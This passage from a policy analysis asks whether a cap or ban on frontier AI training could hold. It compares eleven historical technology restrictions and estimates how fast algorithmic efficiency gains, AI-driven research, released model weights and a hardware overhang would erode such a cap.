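### Nuclear power and geoengineering

American regulators stopped the growth of nuclear power without banning it. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a series of case studies, Jeffrey Heninger reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Between 1978 and 2013, no American company started building a reactor that it later finished.

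Heninger also estimated the losses from this. Replacing coal with nuclear power for a fifth of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, would save $16 billion a year if each megawatt-hour cost $20 less, and the cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 deaths. The financial estimate is fragile. It assumes that Americans could build reactors far more cheaply than they do, and Heninger found almost no direct saving if nuclear power replaced natural gas instead of coal.

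Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed its four plants by 1990. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power. So one country can do without a technology for decades while its neighbour relies on it. This does little harm with electricity, but a ban on machine-learning research in only some countries would not reassure people who fear that a single AI system anywhere could endanger everyone.

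Geoengineering is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate. The best-known proposal is to release fine particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Yet no country has tried it, and until 2006 scientists treated the subject as taboo. Then Paul Crutzen, an editor of a climate journal, wrote about it, and the number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50 in 2009. Researchers planned two outdoor experiments after 2010, but environmental groups campaigned against them and neither took place.

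Governments are unwilling to use geoengineering because they know too little about its risks, partly because opponents have prevented the experiments. Psychedelic researchers complained of a similar circular problem. Law played hardly any part in holding back geoengineering research, since most climate scientists opposed the work and funding agencies followed their advice. This restraint may now be weakening. According to an opinion article in CleanTechnica (2026), private companies such as Stardust are developing the technology for profit and face little regulation.

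The commercial temptation in these cases may have been weak, though. Rick Korzekwa, who summed up the series in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, considers this the biggest reason to question what the cases prove. Cleaner air and a cooler climate benefit everybody, so whoever provides them can charge for only a small part of their value. A large country might gain about $10 billion a year from geoengineering, or 0.1% to 1% of the worldwide benefit. An oil company might gain too little to outweigh its fear of a public backlash. Nuclear power is a better test than geoengineering because a utility can at least sell the electricity. Korzekwa expected the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of either technology.

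### Eleven restrictions compared

The table compares these two cases with the earlier ones. Visibility is how easily an inspector could find a violation. All the ratings are rough.

| Restriction | Capturable value | Actors | Visibility | Substitute | Reach of the law | Result | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | High | Thousands of sellers | Low | Weak | United States | Drinking still about a third lower after some years | 13 years |
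| Psychedelic trials on people | Low | Dozens of researchers, one main supplier | High | Other treatments | Most countries | Almost a full stop | About 15 years |
| Recombinant DNA | Low, later very high | Dozens of laboratories | Medium | Safer experiments | Voluntary, then federal grants | Delay | Two or three years at most |
| Cloned or edited babies | Low so far | A few scientists and clinics | Low | Embryo testing | Many countries | Almost a full stop, one known breach | Over 20 years for cloning |
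| Stem-cell funding | Low | Many laboratories | High | Private and state money | US federal grants | Delay | Two or three years |
| Modified crops | High | A few seed companies | High | Ordinary crops | European Union | Very little planting | Since 1998 |
| CFCs | Modest by the 1980s | Fewer than six major producers | High in total, low for one factory | Good and profitable | Every country | Almost a full stop | Since 1996 in rich countries |
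| Bitcoin mining | High | Many miners | Low if scattered | None | China | Relocation, some secret mining | Since 2021 |
| AI chips | Very high | One dominant seller | Low for chips, high for data centres | Weaker Chinese chips | US exports | Delay in China, probably a few months | Since 2022 |
| New nuclear plants | Moderate | Utilities | High | Coal and gas | United States | Almost a full stop | 35 years |
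| Geoengineering | Low | A few governments and companies | High | Cutting emissions | No single law | No outdoor research by 2023 | Nearly 50 years |

Most of the restrictions that nearly stopped an activity cost the restricted companies little or left them something else to sell. Sandoz had lost interest in LSD, and DuPont expected to earn more from substitutes than from CFCs. Bootleggers and Bitcoin miners could earn a lot and were hard to find, and the law only partly reduced their activity.

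Genetically modified crops are the hardest case for sceptics of legal limits to explain, because the seed companies expected large profits and still lost in Europe. The approval procedure and the supermarkets worked against them, and inspectors can also see what grows in a field.

Inspectors can easily watch a handful of firms, but by Olson's reasoning so few firms can also organise easily. The reach of the law matters most when the restricted work can move to another jurisdiction. Bitcoin mining moved easily, whereas BASF's starch potato had no obvious market elsewhere.

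A worldwide ban on frontier training would involve very high capturable value, no equally good substitute and a law that binds every country. None of the eleven cases has all three. The CFC case comes closest in legal reach, and the AI chip case comes closest in value. The record therefore contains neither a failure nor a success of such a ban.

Eleven cases are too few to settle the matter. Even if each of the first five features in the table could only be high or low, there would be 32 combinations, and most would have no case. The features also occur together, so nobody can tell whether CFCs disappeared because the producers were few, because they had substitutes or because the treaty closed every market. The cases are also famous ones, not a random sample, and systematic research has barely begun. In October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed only three investigated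 cases: nuclear power, geoengineering and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. CFCs and modified crops were among the plausible cases that AI Impacts had not investigated.

### The technologies nobody remembers

Matthijs Maas argued in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how often restraint has worked, because histories give much less space to weapons that were proposed and dropped than to those that were built. People may also assume that an abandoned technology was never workable, even if officials gave it up because of its risks or a treaty.

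Maas's list includes the radiological weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned, the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear-weapons programmes that states started or considered. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. If that account is right, uncertainty about the law was enough to deter them.

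Maas is probably right that cases of restraint are undercounted, but bans that were blocked are missing from the record too, and nobody knows which omission is larger. Many of the abandoned technologies were military projects that only governments wanted to buy, so they are better evidence about arms control than about products with millions of paying customers.

Maas did not expect the same luck with AI either. Three features that had helped earlier restraint seemed weaker or absent in AI: a long development period with no profitable product, a single institution in control of the technology, and public aversion. AI firms now sell each new model while developing the next, so the first feature is even more clearly missing than it was in 2022. Public aversion, however, has grown, at least in the United States, as the exit polls of November 2026 showed.

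### Frontier training and algorithmic research

Frontier training has several features that made restraint easier elsewhere. A few firms do it, in very large buildings, with chips from a handful of suppliers. Korzekwa thought the lessons of nuclear power would apply better to AI if powerful systems needed large facilities and equipment that governments could track, and at present they do. But a data centre is harder to judge from outside than a reactor because, as Korzekwa noted, a building where a company trains an AI model may look just like one where it updates a search engine.

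Frontier training is harder to limit because a developer expects to keep far more value than any utility or CFC producer did, and because narrow AI is a poor substitute for a general model. This suggests that a limit is more likely to fail through blocking or erosion than through evasion.

Algorithmic research has nearly the opposite profile. Thousands of people do it, an inspector would see only someone typing, and a researcher who emigrates takes the knowledge along. This makes researchers harder to catch than frontier firms. They are also weaker lobbyists, because each usually has less to gain when anyone can use a published idea for free. Firms keep some methods secret, though. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that technology specific to one developer could change the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of up to 61. Such secrecy slows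 the spread of methods that would help others stay under a compute limit.

A government might limit only frontier training and leave algorithmic research alone. How long the limit would protect people would then depend on how fast algorithms improve.

### How fast better methods would wear away a cap

Suppose a certain result takes 10^26 operations today, and efficiency triples every year. After *t* years the result takes 10^26 ÷ 3^*t* operations. It reaches 10^25, the limit in Sanders and Casar's bill, when 3^*t* = 10, which gives

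*t* = log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

A model that was illegal to train when the law took effect would become legal about two years later, unless the government lowered the limit or blocked the model under another clause.

Estimates of the yearly gain differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is ten times, with a range of two to 50. One calculation in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is higher. The second limit in the table below, 10^24, is from MIRI's draft treaty.

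| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 | Time from 10^26 to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |
| 50 times | 7 months | 14 months |

Researchers measured these gains while the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year. A cap would end that growth and might also slow the gains.

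In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 improvements used in two leading open-weight models and worked out how much compute the original experiments took. About half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100 chips, or under a cap set at the number of operations used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Nine needed hardly any operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. Barnett concluded that a compute cap alone was unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

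But half of the improvements do not necessarily bring half of the gain. The count also leaves out failed experiments and later tests at a larger scale, so it understates the compute the research used. The compute behind new ideas was also growing by about 2.5 times a year. Barnett calculated that if this growth continued, the typical idea that needed real training runs would take 10^24 operations by 2028, and a cap at that level might then slow progress.

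Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked at the size of the gains instead. They trained small models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute a model then needed to do equally well. An earlier study had put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000 times, but at small scale they could account for a gain of less than 100 times.

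Most of the difference seems to come from one design change. Around 2017 developers replaced the LSTM, a network that reads text one piece at a time, with the transformer, which processes many pieces at once. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest standard, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions was therefore this one invention, which helped more each year because developers kept building larger models.

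A cap would last more than twice as long if the lower total is right. A gain of 22,000 times in 11 years is tenfold every two and a half years, while a gain of 100 times is tenfold every five and a half. But the slower rate applies better to a very strict limit than to one of 10^25 operations, because Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments below about 10^18 operations and extrapolated the rest. Ho thinks they extrapolated too boldly and did not look closely enough at better training data, which may account for much of the recent progress. It is not clear that a cap would stop people from improving data, though it would stop them from training larger models to generate it.

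Researchers short of compute would also change what they look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that while compute is plentiful, nobody has much reason to search for methods that work best in small runs. If a cap lasted for years, researchers might find such methods. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that some existing improvements already help at every size, but that the most important ones tend to need scale.

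Small experiments may be more useful than most developers have assumed. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as four million parameters, each in under an hour on one chip. They could reliably predict how larger models would perform after trying 256 combinations of settings, such as the size of each adjustment during training, but not after trying four or 16. One chip can complete 256 one-hour runs in less than 11 days. They then used the method on a design question that had once occupied the field for years. However, their largest model had 268 million parameters, and a model with a trillion would be nearly 4,000 times larger. They warn that small errors grow when researchers extrapolate.

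A strict cap would therefore probably slow algorithmic research a good deal without ending it. A cap alone might be enough for a delay of two or three years, but for a delay of ten years, a government would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict the research itself.

### When AI does the research

All this assumes that people do the research. If AI does it, laws that rely on licensing, interviewing or dismissing researchers become much less effective, because a company or a hobbyist can run more copies of a program without hiring anyone.

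AI agents were already contributing to small-scale training research in the spring of 2026. METR (2026) reports that by April, agents had earned four of the recent records in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. The following month, Prime Intellect let two agents work for two weeks on a related contest to train the model in as few steps as possible (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026). The agents made about 10,000 runs and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

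That is an improvement of 2 per cent, and it took about 14,000 hours of chip time. But 16 chips could do that much work in about five weeks, and MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone own 16 H100s without inspection.

Agents did less well in other tests from that period. In July METR made an early estimate that agents given more than $10,000 to spend on the first contest achieved no more than people would have for $3,000. *MLS-Bench* (2026) found that agents generally did worse when allowed to choose how to divide limited compute among experiments, which is the skill a researcher would need under a cap. Both results predate the strongest models of autumn 2026, so they probably understate what agents can now do.

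How much a cap would hold back AI researchers depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this using the spending of four leading laboratories between 2014 and 2024. When they measured computing power directly, the laboratories seemed able to replace it with staff quite easily, but when they counted how many experiments of nearly frontier size a laboratory could run, staff seemed unable to replace experiments at all. Whitfill and Wu could not determine which result is right from these data, because they had only 27 yearly observations and assumed that every laboratory always devoted the same share of its computing to research.

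Capable models also change what inspectors have to look for. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. If a model that could do most AI research already existed, a government would have to watch small clusters as well as large data centres. Ordering the developer to delete the model would not be enough, because nobody has a way to prove that no copy is left. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable disk.

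Once a model's weights are public, a government cannot stop people from using it by giving orders to the developer. Anyone who had downloaded the model before a ban could still run it, modify it and use it for research. The capabilities of the best model released before the ban would therefore remain available to everyone. A ban on frontier training could still work, because researchers would need chips to run the better experiments a model suggested. Released models would weaken the ban much more once one could make large algorithmic gains on a few chips.

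Barnett sorts the obstacles to restraint by how easily governments could reverse them. Barnett classes the influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspections as reversible, and continued algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If that is right, a law that passes late may fail even with overwhelming support. Barnett works for MIRI, which campaigns for an early halt, and concedes that nobody knows where the point of no return lies. Still, the asymmetry is hard to dispute, since nobody has ever recalled a published algorithm, while governments have changed their minds about inspectors many times.

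### Whether a long ban would need a police state

Some critics accept that a short ban could work but fear what a long one would require. As methods improve, training a dangerous model takes fewer chips, so the government would have to inspect smaller and smaller computers, perhaps eventually those in people's homes. Barnett agrees that limits on compute would become unworkable if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

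The rates above suggest how soon that might happen. One H100 performs about 10^22 operations in a year at 40 per cent of its top speed. Efficiency would have to rise 10,000-fold for it to produce, in that year, a result that takes 10^26 operations today. That would take a little over eight years if efficiency tripled every year, and four years if it rose tenfold every year. At the rate that Gundlach and colleagues could account for at small scale, it would take 22 years.

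Supporters of a ban reply that it can be narrow. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website for two MIRI researchers' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that most people would hardly notice a ban, because they do not own dozens of top AI chips. They could keep using today's chatbots, which would improve less often. The page adds that American states license hairdressers without being called police states.

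This is a good answer for the first few years. After that it depends on slowing improvements in algorithms, so the burden shifts from chip owners to researchers. Barnett suggests that governments keep track of the people able to advance the frontier and regularly interview them about their work. There are so few of them that a state could hardly recruit many for a secret programme without other states noticing. Regular interviews are much less intrusive than searching homes, but they still intrude on people who have done nothing wrong, and courts in the United States might object. A ban would also drive away investment and students, which would slow algorithmic progress without any surveillance, though nobody knows how much of the work would stop as a result.

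### Whether progress would leap once the ban ended

The other objection is that capabilities might jump when a ban on frontier training ended. Chips would keep improving during the ban, and developers could then use all the accumulated improvement at once. Capabilities might reach the level they would have reached without a ban, but in months instead of years, so society would have less time to adapt. People who work on AI policy call this a hardware overhang.

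Better chips alone would not produce a huge leap when a ban ended. The computing power that a dollar buys for training grows about 1.3-fold a year, or 3.7-fold in five years. Before the ban, the largest training runs were growing by more than that in a single year, mostly because firms spent more. The larger danger is that firms would have money and chips ready when the ban ended.

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger looked for such leaps in several hundred graphs of technological progress. The closest match was the land speed record. It did not change for most of the period from 1939 to 1963, at first because of the war, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Then drivers put jet engines in cars, and the record rose very fast for two years but did not quite reach the earlier trend.

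Heninger offers several reasons why such leaps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely; guidelines followed the halt on recombinant DNA research, for example. Investors and skilled people move to other fields and are slow to return. If the banned activity was a major source of demand for a component, manufacturers have less reason to improve it. Another reason, seen in nuclear power, is that builders learn by building. Even advocates of nuclear power hope only to return to the construction costs of the 1960s, not to the far lower costs that the old trend would have reached by now.

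The third reason is the weakest one for AI, and it conflicts with the reply to the surveillance objection. A narrow ban would let people keep using existing chatbots, so companies would keep buying chips to run them, and Nvidia would keep improving those chips. The less disruptive supporters make the ban, the more computing power would be available when it ended. A ban that also stopped the use of AI would leave fewer chips, but it would have far more opponents.

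Governments could avoid much of the leap by raising the limit in steps instead of removing it. If they tripled a cap of 10^25 each year, developers would need more than four years to get back to 10^27. Developers would press for larger steps throughout, and the legislature would have to refuse every time.
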